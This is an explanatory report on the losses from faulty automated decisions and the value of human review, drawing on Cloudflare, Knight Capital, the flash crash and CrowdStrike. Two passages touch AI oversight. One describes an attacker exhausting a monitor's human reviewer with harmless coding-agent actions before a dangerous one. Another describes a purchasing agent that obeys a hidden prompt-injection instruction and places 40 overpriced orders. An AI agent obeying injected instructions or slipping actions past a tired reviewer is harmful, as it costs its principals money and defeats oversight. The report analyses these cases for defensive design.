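Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and its customers can block requests based on that score. Because attackers change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare's systems rebuild the file listing the traits the model should look at every few minutes and send it to every machine in the network (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits, but on November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled it with duplicate entries that pushed it past the software's limit of 200. The software crashed, and visitors to customers'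 sites saw error pages. An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also turned away real visitors.

The table divides Cloudflare's own timeline into stages. The last column shows what the faulty payment filter would lose in the same time.

| Stage | Time (UTC) | Duration | Loss to the payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
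| Noticing the failure | 11:28 to 11:31 | 3 minutes | $12,500 |
| Diagnosing the cause | 11:31 to 13:37 | 2 hours 6 minutes | $525,000 |
| Choosing a remedy and stopping the bad files | 13:37 to 14:24 | 47 minutes | $196,000 |
| Installing a good file | 14:24 to 14:30 | 6 minutes | $25,000 |

Elsewhere in its report, Cloudflare gives the start time as 11:20, which would make the first stage 11 minutes long. Some services did not fully recover until 17:06. Even so, an instant alarm would have saved the payment company very little of the total of about $758,000, because diagnosis took more than two-thirds of the time.

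Engineers were slow to diagnose the fault, partly because the symptoms came and went. Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, so at first some files were good and others bad, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to fail at the same time.

At 13:05, half an hour before they were confident of the cause, they reduced the harm by switching two services to an earlier version of the software, which the fault affected less. A payment company could go further by returning to last week's filter as soon as an alarm sounds and diagnosing the fault later. If noticing took three minutes and the switch took five, the faulty update would cost about $33,000. This assumes that the update is the cause and that last week's version still works.

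### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

During a failure on August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital removed new software and made the failure worse (US Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. To take part in a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote code that reused an old on-off setting. That setting had once activated a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and had not retested the feature. Over several days starting on July 27, 2012, Knight installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and no second person checked the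 work.

When the new program began on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough shares because it no longer had a counter to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

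Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". These messages could have warned Knight, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average pace of the failure, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit.

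Staff then looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Staff could have disconnected the router without knowing which code was at fault. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

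How much would a faster stop have saved? Some accounts put the loss at $440 million, including Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. If it accumulated steadily, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to

$440 million × 5/45 ≈ $49 million

or about $51 million on the SEC's figure. The loss was probably not steady, however. The attempted repair spread the fault to more servers partway through. Knight's own trades also moved prices against it. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. And a larger unwanted position is usually harder to sell without a further loss. If the loss per share had grown in proportion to the number of shares, the total would have grown with the square of the time, and five minutes would have cost only about $5.7 million. So $49 million is a rough figure,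 and probably too high.

Srivastava and Sah reach a different number by a different route. They calculate expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the severity of that harm. They estimate that tighter oversight, including a halt within five minutes and human approval of unusual orders, would have reduced Knight's expected loss to about $74 million:

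0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million ≈ $74 million

The 0.15 is their assumption, and the calculation does not depend on the five minutes. Their formula separates a wrong output from its execution, which is useful for assessing a control that blocks bad orders before they reach the market. But a halt after five minutes reduces the harm without preventing the first five minutes of trading, so an analyst should account for it through the exposure window.

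### Faults that grow

Some faults speed up because their effects return as inputs. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the joint report of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length.

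At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from fast traders reselling contracts they had just bought, which Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, calls "hot potato" trading. The extra volume made the program sell faster, which Kyle thinks probably increased its effect on prices.

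A simplified model shows when such a loop runs away. Let *m* be the number of trades that result from each contract the program sells, including the sale itself. Then

volume next minute = ordinary volume + 0.09 × m × volume this minute

If *m* is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times its ordinary level. If *m* is 15, each minute's volume is at least 1.35 times the last, and after ten minutes it is about 75 times the ordinary level. Volume keeps growing instead of settling once *m* reaches 1/0.09, or about 11. A program could therefore run safely for years and become dangerous on a day when contracts changed hands a little more often.

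By 2:45:28 buyers' outstanding orders had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed to act when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price down by more than six index points, about half a percent. During the pause traders could place and cancel orders but not trade, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. Prices stabilized and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program, the original source of pressure, continued selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

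The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, but a single case does not prove it. The fund's role in the crash is also disputed. As Kirilenko and colleagues report, the data firm Nanex argues that the fund never placed orders priced to trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. These traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The market could fail without any program malfunctioning, and testing each program separately might have revealed no fault.

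The pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The SEC approved a safeguard for individual stocks the following month. Exchanges would stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five, according to CNN's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

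How much harm a fast stop prevents depends on whether the rate of harm grows. The following table compares the faulty payment filter with a hypothetical trading fault that loses $1,000 in its first ten minutes and, in each later ten-minute period, twice as much as in the period before.

| Time since the fault began | Filter (steady loss) | Trading fault (doubling every ten minutes) |
|---|---|---|
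| 10 minutes | $42,000 | $1,000 |
| 30 minutes | $125,000 | $7,000 |
| 1 hour | $250,000 | $63,000 |
| 90 minutes | $375,000 | $511,000 |
| 2 hours | $500,000 | $4,095,000 |

For the first hour, the filter fault has caused larger losses than the trading fault. But stopping the trading fault at 110 minutes instead of 120 would save about $2 million, while the same change for the filter fault would save $42,000.

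Exponential growth eventually reaches a limit. Suppose customers retry their blocked payments, and the filter treats the retries as a sign of fraud and blocks more payments. Even if it blocks every payment, the loss can't exceed about $833,000 an hour. Retries can also cause problems after a repair. When Cloudflare restored its file, a backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed its customer dashboard, which worked poorly for most of another hour.

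### Harm that continues after the fault is withdrawn

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it released an update that made Windows computers crash, and it withdrew the update at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, which averages about 109,000 a minute over the 78 minutes before the withdrawal.

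CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to an update that required the software to check a 21st value when the software supplied only 20. The software read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had released four earlier updates of the same type without trouble, but those accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to check it. Their success therefore didn't show that an update requiring the check would be safe.

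CrowdStrike stopped distributing the faulty update in little over an hour, but recovery took more than a week. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Some that had received it crashed again before they could download the correction, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for them. Staff had to apply it to each computer by hand unless they could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows installations online passed 97% of the pre-update level by July 24 and reached about 99% on July 29, a shortfall within the usual weekly variation of about 1%.

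The 78 minutes limited how many computers crashed. The severity of each crash depended on how long that computer stayed out of use:

harm per error = immediate harm + harm per hour × hours until repair

The same problem would arise at the payment company if a clerk had to release each blocked payment by hand. One hour of the faulty update blocks 12,500 legitimate payments. At six minutes each, 50 clerks would need 25 hours to release them all, and the average customer would wait about half that time. After a two-hour fault, twice as many customers would wait twice as long on average, so the total waiting time would be four times as great. Harm can therefore grow faster than the exposure window even when a fault makes errors at a steady rate.

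### Automatic limits

When a system can do serious damage before anyone reacts, its owner has to build the limits in beforehand. One such limit is the staged release of new versions. If a faulty update first reaches 1% of payments, it handles 417 an hour, and the loss falls by a factor of 100:

417 × 0.30 × $20 ≈ $2,500 an hour

With the faulty version handling 1% of payments, five minutes would cost about $210 and eight hours about $20,000. The fault would still show quickly at that share, because a sound version would wrongly block about one payment a day and the faulty version about two a minute. The company would have to record which version handled each payment, or the new version's errors might go unnoticed among the old version's. A version that only doubled the routine error rate would be much harder to identify, since it would make about 14 errors in a week instead of 7, and by then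 the next update would be due.

CrowdStrike was already releasing its main software in stages, but it sent rapid updates to all its customers at once. After the crash, it began sending these updates to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, with time between them to watch for problems. Cloudflare had released its database change in stages, but not the file that depended on it. Staged releases have to cover everything that can alter a decision, including files that people don't usually think of as software.

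The stages of a rollout must also test the new behavior to be useful. Knight installed its code over several days, but the program that would use it did not start until August 1, so Knight could not see during the rollout how the eighth server would handle the program's orders.

The main argument against staged release is that it delays protection, which matters when thieves are already exploiting a weakness. Suppose an urgent update would prevent $10,000 of fraud an hour. Limiting it to 1% of payments for 15 minutes gives up about $2,500. If the update has a 1% chance of being faulty, and a fault running everywhere for an hour would lose $250,000, the expected saving from the trial is also about $2,500. A 15-minute trial would therefore roughly pay for itself if the fault showed within that time, while a six-hour trial would cost far more than it saved. Ordinary weekly updates are less urgent,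 so the company can test them for longer.

Caps limit harm even if nobody notices the fault. Suppose the payment company lets the filter block at most 500 payments an hour, well above the usual number. Even if every block is wrong, the loss is at most $10,000 an hour. A cap on the total is stronger because it limits the loss however long the staff take to respond. If the filter may block only 1,000 payments before a person has to reset it, the faulty update reaches the cap in about five minutes and can cost at most $20,000.

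When Knight failed, an SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have automatic controls to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight had reviewed its compliance before the failure, but it mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked as intended and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

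A system also needs a safe way to respond when it reaches a limit. Cloudflare's software had a limit of 200 traits and crashed because it had no way to continue after receiving more. It could have kept using the previous file. A circuit breaker, which stops a process entirely when some measurement crosses a threshold, suits a stock market because five seconds without trading do little harm. But if the payment company stopped its filter, it would have to hold every payment or let every thief through. Returning to the previous version is usually better.

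A cap on blocked payments has a weakness that a cap on Knight's trading would not have had. It would stop the filter during a real wave of fraud, when the filter should block more payments than usual. Thieves who learned of the cap could trigger it with many obviously fraudulent payments, then send better disguised ones. The company could instead watch for complaints from customers whose legitimate payments were blocked, though these are a noisy signal.

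### Fast alarms and false alarms

An alarm that sounds after one bad minute will often be wrong, and one that waits for an hour of bad minutes will be expensive. A cumulative-sum detector is a compromise that adds up evidence over time. In a simple version, the detector begins with a score of zero. It adds 1 after each minute with an unusually high number of complaints and subtracts 1 after each normal minute, but the score never falls below zero:

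new score = max(0, old score ± 1)

The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. If six minutes in a row are bad, bad, normal, bad, bad, bad, the score goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, and with a threshold of 4 the alarm sounds in the sixth minute. A long run of normal minutes leaves the score at zero, so it doesn't delay the response to a later fault.

Suppose complaints are unusually high in 10% of ordinary minutes and in 90% of minutes during a fault, and that each minute is independent of the others. If *p* is the probability of a bad minute, the average time to rise from a score of 0 to 1 is 1/*p* minutes. Each later step takes

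time for this step = [1 + (1 − p) × time for the step before] / p

because a normal minute sends the score back down a step. Adding the steps gives the average time until an alarm. With *p* at 10%, this is the time between false alarms, and with *p* at 90% it is the delay in detecting a fault. The last column gives the faulty update's loss during the delay if it handles all payments.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a fault | Loss before the alarm |
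|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 1.1 minutes | $4,600 |
| 2 | 1.8 hours | 2.3 minutes | $9,800 |
| 3 | 17 hours | 3.6 minutes | $15,000 |
| 4 | 6.4 days | 4.8 minutes | $20,200 |
| 5 | 58 days | 6.1 minutes | $25,400 |
| 6 | 17 months | 7.3 minutes | $30,600 |

Raising the threshold by 1 adds just over a minute to the delay but makes false alarms about nine times less frequent. At a threshold of 1, the alarm would sound more than a hundred times a day, and staff would soon ignore it, as Knight's staff ignored their e-mails.

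The best threshold depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose each one costs $1,000 in staff time and disruption. The company expects 1% of its 52 updates a year to be faulty, or 0.52 a year.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Their cost | Expected loss before true alarms | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57 | $57,000 | $10,500 | $67,500 |
| 5 | 6.3 | $6,300 | $13,200 | $19,500 |
| 6 | 0.7 | $700 | $15,900 | $16,600 |
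| 7 | 0.08 | $80 | $18,600 | $18,700 |

A threshold of 6 costs the least here. If an alarm shut down the filter and let fraud through, a false alarm would cost much more and the best threshold would be higher. If an alarm only switched 1% of payments back to the old version, the company could tolerate far more false alarms.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that bad minutes are independent. On the day of a big sale, complaints might stay high for an hour because customers are making more payments, and the detector would sound a false alarm within minutes at any threshold in the table. Comparing complaints with the number of payments would help, and so would comparing the new version with the old one over the same period.

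Customers also need time to discover that a payment has failed and report it. If this takes 20 minutes, the faulty update costs another $83,000 before the detector receives any complaints, whatever its threshold. Limiting the update to 1% of payments would reduce this cost to about $830.

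## When human review is worth the delay

Alarms and caps limit the damage from a fault that affects many payments at once, but they don't help the 100 or so customers the filter wrongly blocks on an ordinary day. A clerk could catch many of these errors by checking decisions before they take effect (prior review) or afterwards (later review). Both cost money, and prior review also makes people wait.

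### The threshold for a single decision

Suppose a decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, and an error would do harm *H*. Reviewers catch a share *d* of wrong decisions, which is their detection rate. Prior review of the decision then prevents an expected loss of *pdH*, and it is worthwhile if

p × d × H > review cost + delay cost

If a review costs $0.50, the detection rate is 80% and the harm is $20, the break-even probability with no cost of delay is

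p = 0.50 / (0.80 × 20) ≈ 3.1%

If the wait costs the customer another $0.30 on average, the threshold for review rises to 5%. This assumes reviewers catch 80% of errors. If they caught only 40%, the threshold would double.

The filter's routine error rate of 1 in 10,000 is far below these thresholds. Reviewing all one million payments would cost $500,000 a day in staff time and save $1,600. But the filter's routine errors all occur among the payments it blocks. Suppose it blocks 1,000 payments a day, of which 900 are fraudulent and 100 are legitimate. Then 10% of blocked payments are errors, twice the 5% threshold. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $800, including the cost of delay, and save $1,600.

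Greater harm lowers the threshold. For a payroll that would cost $100,000 if wrongly blocked, it is

p = 0.80 / (0.80 × 100,000) = 1 in 100,000

A clerk should therefore check any payroll the filter is about to block, even if the filter is 99.99% certain of fraud.

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they do so a share *g* of the time, and each such mistake does harm *G*, the rule becomes

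p × d × H > review cost + delay cost + (1 − p) × g × G

Suppose clerks release 1% of the fraudulent payments they review, and the company loses an average of $200 on each. The threshold for ordinary payments rises from 5% to about 16%. Reviewing all 1,000 blocked payments now loses money, because the nine fraudulent payments that clerks release each day cost $1,800, more than the $1,600 that the reviews save. The company would do better to review only the blocks most likely to be wrong, which requires a separate estimate of *p* for each payment.

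### When the system misjudges its own errors

The engineer C. K. Chow analysed a rule of this kind in 1970 for machines that classify patterns, such as printed characters. Under Chow's reject option, the machine should decline to classify an item when its chance of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. For the payment filter, declining means passing the payment to a clerk, and the ratio is 0.80/20, or 4%. The earlier figure of 5% is higher because it allows for clerks who miss a fifth of the errors.

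Both versions need the system to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match its results. If it gives each of 1,000 decisions a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 should be wrong. If the filter gives 200 of its daily blocks a 2% chance of error when the true rate is 20%, a 5% threshold leaves them all unreviewed, although reviewing them would cost $160 and save $640. If the filter is too cautious and gives 200 blocks a 10% chance of error when the true rate is 1%, the company spends $160 on reviews to save $32.

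The company can find such mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the filter's high-confidence decisions. If clerks checked 20 of the overconfident blocks each day, they would find about 22 errors a week instead of the two or so expected from the filter's own figures.

A faulty update could make a confidence threshold useless. If the new version wrongly blocks 30% of payments and its confidence in those decisions is always above the threshold, the clerks see none of them. If its confidence is always below the threshold, they receive 12,500 extra cases an hour.

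Some systems cannot separate safe decisions from dangerous ones well enough for a risk threshold to help. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a language model to score the risk of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or installing software. Most were deliberately hard to judge. Turan treated letting through one of the most dangerous actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so asking a person is worthwhile if the chance of such an action exceeds 2%. The best policy by that weighting was to ask about almost everything. A setting that let no dangerous action through also stopped nearly every safe one.

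### Queues

At one minute each, reviewing a million payments a day would take about 16,700 hours, or 2,080 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the 1,000 blocked payments would take about 17 hours, which the company could cover by keeping one clerk on duty at all times.

Because cases arrive irregularly, reviewers need some spare time to prevent long queues. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary at random around an average. In that model,

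average time in the system = average review time / (1 − load)

where the load is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. These are the results for one-minute reviews:

| Cases a day | Load | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 3.3 minutes |
| 1,152 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 1,368 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 1,426 | 99% | 100 minutes |

From the second row to the third, the number of cases rises by 19% and the delay quadruples. At 1,440 cases a day or more, the queue keeps growing. Keeping up with the faulty update would take more than 200 extra clerks working at once.

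The cost of delay depends on how many other cases the company sends to review. If a five-minute wait costs $0.30, a 20-minute wait costs $1.20 and raises the review threshold from 5% to nearly 11%. A company that raises its threshold as the queue lengthens sends fewer cases to review, which shortens the queue. With a fixed threshold, clerks on a busy afternoon would review cases that were no longer worth the wait while a blocked payroll waited behind them.

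### Reviewers who tire

Turan also simulated a reviewer whose attention declines. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 10, 25 or 50 cases. The detection rate then falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that either the software allows or the tired reviewer approves.

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
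|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything is less safe than reviewing about two-thirds. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that the study tested no real reviewers. It also depends on having only one reviewer. If five people shared the 125 actions and each stayed fresh for their 25, they could review everything and let no danger through. The simulation is therefore an argument against overloading a fixed number of reviewers, which a company can also avoid by hiring more.

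An attacker could tire the reviewer by submitting many harmless actions before a harmful one. In the simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sends only 26% does not tire the reviewer until the attacker has submitted about 100. Thieves could do the same to payment clerks by sending many small, odd-looking payments before a large one.

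Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because the truth about a payment usually comes out later, so a bank can measure whether its software or its staff are more accurate. Having that record removes one difficulty in judging a coding agent, which is that people disagree about what counts as risky. But payment clerks presumably get tired too, although the bank can measure the effect by comparing their decisions early and late in a shift with what later turned out to be fraud.

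### Choosing a level of automation

Srivastava and Sah apply similar reasoning to a whole system. In their formula for expected loss, only the probability that a failure turns into harm depends on the level of automation, *A*, which runs from 0 to 1. The total cost per decision is

cost of running the system + cost of oversight + P(failure) × P(harm | failure, A) × severity

More automation reduces running and oversight costs but increases expected harm. The best level of automation is the point where the savings from adding a little more would exactly equal the increase in expected harm.

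One way to score a system's automation is to rate its authority to decide, how hard it is to override and how long people take to notice a failure, then use the highest rating. This is a sensible precaution. A system that needs a clerk's approval for every decision still counts as highly automated if nobody would notice its errors for months.

In their invented example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month, and 3% involve a failure that would cost $50,000 if it took effect. With little oversight, 85% of failures take effect, and with human review 15% do. The saving per application is

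0.03 × (0.85 − 0.15) × $50,000 = $1,050

At $100,000 a month, or $100 per application, oversight is worthwhile. This follows from applying the review rule to an average application, with a detection rate that depends on the level of oversight.

Their reading of Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss is much less convincing. They set the actual loss equal to the expected loss and solve for the probability that a software release fails:

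$440 million ≈ P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million

P(failure) ≈ 0.98

An expected loss is an average over many releases, including those that went well, but $440 million is what Knight lost in the one that went wrong. By the same reasoning, the owner of a $500,000 house who suffers $440,000 of fire damage could conclude that the house burns almost every year. The 98% mainly reflects an assumption about how much Knight could have lost. If that amount were $1 billion instead of $500 million, the same calculation would give 49%. The 0.9 is also questionable, because it is a score for Knight's level of automation, used as if it were a probability of harm. In the lending example, the same score corresponds to a probability of 0.85.

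The mistake greatly exaggerates the value of oversight. If stricter controls cut the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15, they save about $368 million per release at a 98% failure rate, but only $3.75 million at a 1% rate. Srivastava and Sah consider oversight an obvious bargain at $1 million to $5 million a year, but at the lower failure rate it would only roughly pay for itself at a firm with one risky release a year. Knight's loss is good evidence of how severe a failure can be, but estimating how often releases fail would require counting the ones that didn't fail as well.

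Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that their framework still needs testing on real data, and that the probability of failure may depend on automation. For example, a firm that trusts its software may test it less.

### Errors that spread

If every unreviewed decision of a given kind carries the same expected harm, the best policy is to review all of them or none. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a reason for reviewing only some. In their model, *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of a review and *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action. Errors can spread through other unreviewed actions, and β measures how much worse this makes them. The average cost per action is

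T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviews, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. To find the cheapest share, set the slope of the curve to zero:

−c + h + 2βha = 0

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

With a review cost of $0.50, an expected harm of $0.20 and β at 1.5, the result is 0.30/0.60, so the company should review half the actions. The average cost is then $0.425, compared with $0.50 for reviewing either everything or nothing. With the same review cost and β, the company should review nothing if the expected harm is below $0.125 and everything if it is above $0.50.

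The payment filter's routine errors cost an average of $0.002 per decision. Random review of all payments would be worthwhile only if β were above about 124. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has measured these quantities in a real system, so we can't yet tell whether such a figure is absurd. They add that the law may require human review whatever it costs, as with some decisions that have legal effects on a person, and that a company can't review more actions than its staff can handle.

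When one fault causes many errors, finding any of them can expose the rest, so even a small amount of review is valuable. The model leaves out this important benefit. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's prices. The agent then places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If a clerk had been checking a random 10% of orders and could recognise the problem on sight, about nine bad orders, on average, would have gone through before the clerk saw one and stopped the agent, a reduction of almost 80%. In the formula, with β at 1.5, reviewing 10% of actions reduces harm by only about 15%, because each review prevents just one action and whatever spreads from it.

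### How often to check afterwards

Later review can find such faults without making anyone wait, so the main choice is how often to do it. Let each check cost *k*, let faults begin *f* times an hour on average, and let a fault do *D* dollars of damage an hour until someone finds it. If checks are *T* hours apart, a fault that begins at a random moment runs for an average of T/2 hours. The average cost per hour is

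k/T + fDT/2

Frequent checks increase the first term and infrequent ones the second. Setting the slope to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2k / (fD))

The payment company has a 1% chance of a faulty update each week, or about 0.00006 faults an hour, and a faulty update costs it $250,000 an hour. If each check costs $200, the best interval between checks is about 5.2 hours.

| Time between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Expected damage per hour | Total per hour |
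|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $200 | $7 | $207 |
| 5.2 hours | $39 | $39 | $77 |
| 1 day | $8 | $179 | $187 |
| 1 week | $1 | $1,250 | $1,251 |

These figures assume that a check always finds the fault. If it finds the fault only 80% of the time, the best interval falls to 4.2 hours.

In this example every major fault begins with an update, whereas the formula also assumes that a fault may begin at any moment. The company should therefore concentrate its checks just after each update. A single check ten minutes after the weekly update costs $200. A faulty update does about $42,000 of damage in that time, so the expected damage is $417 a week. The total is $617 a week, compared with about $13,000 for a check every five hours. If the early check misses a fifth of faulty updates, a second check is worth its $200 if the next one would otherwise be more than 24 minutes away.

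Other faults are unrelated to updates, such as when a bank changes the format of its address records. Suppose such a fault doubles the routine error rate about once a year, at a cost of $83 an hour. The formula then gives an interval of eight or nine days between checks. So the company might check closely after each update and roughly once a week otherwise.

Human checks become expensive at higher speeds. If the filter made 10,000 decisions a second and everything else stayed the same, the best interval between checks would be about 11 minutes. The checks and damage would together cost almost $20 million a year, so automatic alarms would be a better defense.

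For quality that declines gradually, Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a different interval. The time a system can run before someone has to intervene is

(best sustainable quality − minimum quality − allowance for complexity) / rate of decline

In a partly reconstructed software-development process, this gives (0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046)/0.012, or about 5.3 units of time. The formula ignores the cost of a check and the damage from poor quality, so it suits a system that must meet a fixed standard, perhaps under a contract. It doesn't protect against a bad update, which could use up the whole margin in a second. It also overestimated the available time by about 20% in Azevedo's simulations, so a cautious operator would intervene sooner.

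Azevedo also derives the share of decisions that people must review to reach a quality target:

share to review = (target − unreviewed quality) / [(1 − unreviewed quality) × detection rate]

Suppose 55% of a system's outputs are right and reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see. To get 80% of outputs right, they must review about 85% of them. Reviewing every output would raise the share that are right only to about 84%, so reaching 90% would require a better system or better reviewers.

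Good reviewers can also hide a decline in the system they correct, which Azevedo calls masking. If clerks release 80 of the 100 payments a filter wrongly blocks each day, 20 customers suffer an error. If the filter's errors then double, clerks who still catch 80% of them release 160, and 40 customers suffer. That is still fewer than the 100 affected before the clerks started, so the company might not notice the filter's decline. To detect it, the company should record each of the filter's decisions before a clerk changes it. Azevedo tested the theory only on simulated and reconstructed data, but the arithmetic applies to any reviewer who catches a steady share of errors.

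### When waiting does harm

So far delay has been a cost of a few cents, but sometimes it is the main danger. Consider a security program that finds malware on an office computer and can disconnect the machine at once. Suppose the malware does $100 of damage a minute, the program is wrong one time in 20, and a needless disconnection costs $500. Waiting 20 minutes for a person's approval costs an average of

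0.95 × 20 × $100 = $1,900

and prevents an expected loss of only

0.05 × 0.80 × $500 = $20

The program should disconnect the computer before a person reviews the decision, because staff can easily reconnect it. For payments, the reversible choice is to hold the money, since the company can release a held payment but may never recover one that has reached a thief.

The alternative to a fast system is often a slow process that also makes errors. Suppose clerks used to review 5,000 suspicious payments a day, of which 4,100 were legitimate. They wrongly refused 100 of the legitimate payments, and each decision took a day. An automated filter that replaces the clerks makes the same number of errors, but it spares the other 4,000 legitimate customers a day's wait. A company that compared the filter with a perfect clerk would overlook this benefit.

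*Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) discusses arguments for and against fast decisions. The US Constitution guarantees defendants a speedy trial, even if a longer one might be more accurate. But a fast process can also cause problems elsewhere. Social media companies sped up moderation with software that made many mistakes, then had to build slow appeals processes when users demanded them. When Indiana automated its welfare enrollment, the contract measured how quickly call centers responded but not whether their decisions were right, and workers closed cases too early. If each wrong block by the payment filter later takes a clerk six minutes at $0.50 a minute, the company should add $3 to the $20 of harm.

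Waiting can also make a decision more accurate. Susser gives the example of a tweet that threatens to kill someone but turns out to be from a friend who had been lured to a surprise party. A moderator who acted within a second would not know that. A customer might confirm an unusual payment within a few minutes, so a short hold could lower the chance of error even before a clerk looked at it.

Susser argues more broadly that the pace of decisions matters to the people affected, even when the decisions are correct. Credit bureaus once updated scores roughly every month but now adjust them constantly, which gives borrowers less time to notice a mistake and recover from it. People also need time to understand a decision before they can accept or challenge it. If decisions come too fast and too often, they may seem impossible to contest and lose their legitimacy. Susser presents these points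 about people's experience as speculation and does not claim that speed is always bad. These effects are hard to include in the review rule because a correct decision has no error to multiply by a probability.

Some people also get more time than others before a decision takes effect. Facebook had better-trained staff do an extra review before removing posts by celebrities and politicians, while ordinary users' posts went through the faster standard process. Some lenders install devices that can disable a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment. They use these mostly on borrowers with poor credit and give other borrowers time to catch up.

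The review rule can produce the same inequality if a company measures harm only in dollars. Clerks would check every blocked payroll, while the software alone would decide whether a customer with $70 left after rent could pay a $20 bill. One remedy is to let customers request a quick human check when the filter blocks their payment. If each day 80 of the 100 legitimate customers requested a check, but only 90 of the 900 thieves did, 47% of the requests would concern real errors. That is well above the 16% threshold, so the checks would be worth their cost even at $20 of harm per error. Customers who did not request a check would gain nothing, and they might include those who most needed the money.

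## How well human and automated reviewers catch errors

The review rule for the payment filter assumes that clerks catch 80% of the errors they see. If a review costs $0.50 and an error does $20 of harm, a payment is then worth checking when its chance of error exceeds 3.1%. If clerks catch only half of the errors, the threshold rises to

0.50 / (0.50 × 20) = 5%

The table adds two costs from the same example. The customer's wait costs $0.30, and clerks release 1% of the fraudulent payments they review, at an average loss of $200 each.

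| Detection rate | Threshold with review cost only | With the cost of delay | With clerks' mistakes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1% | 5% | 16% |
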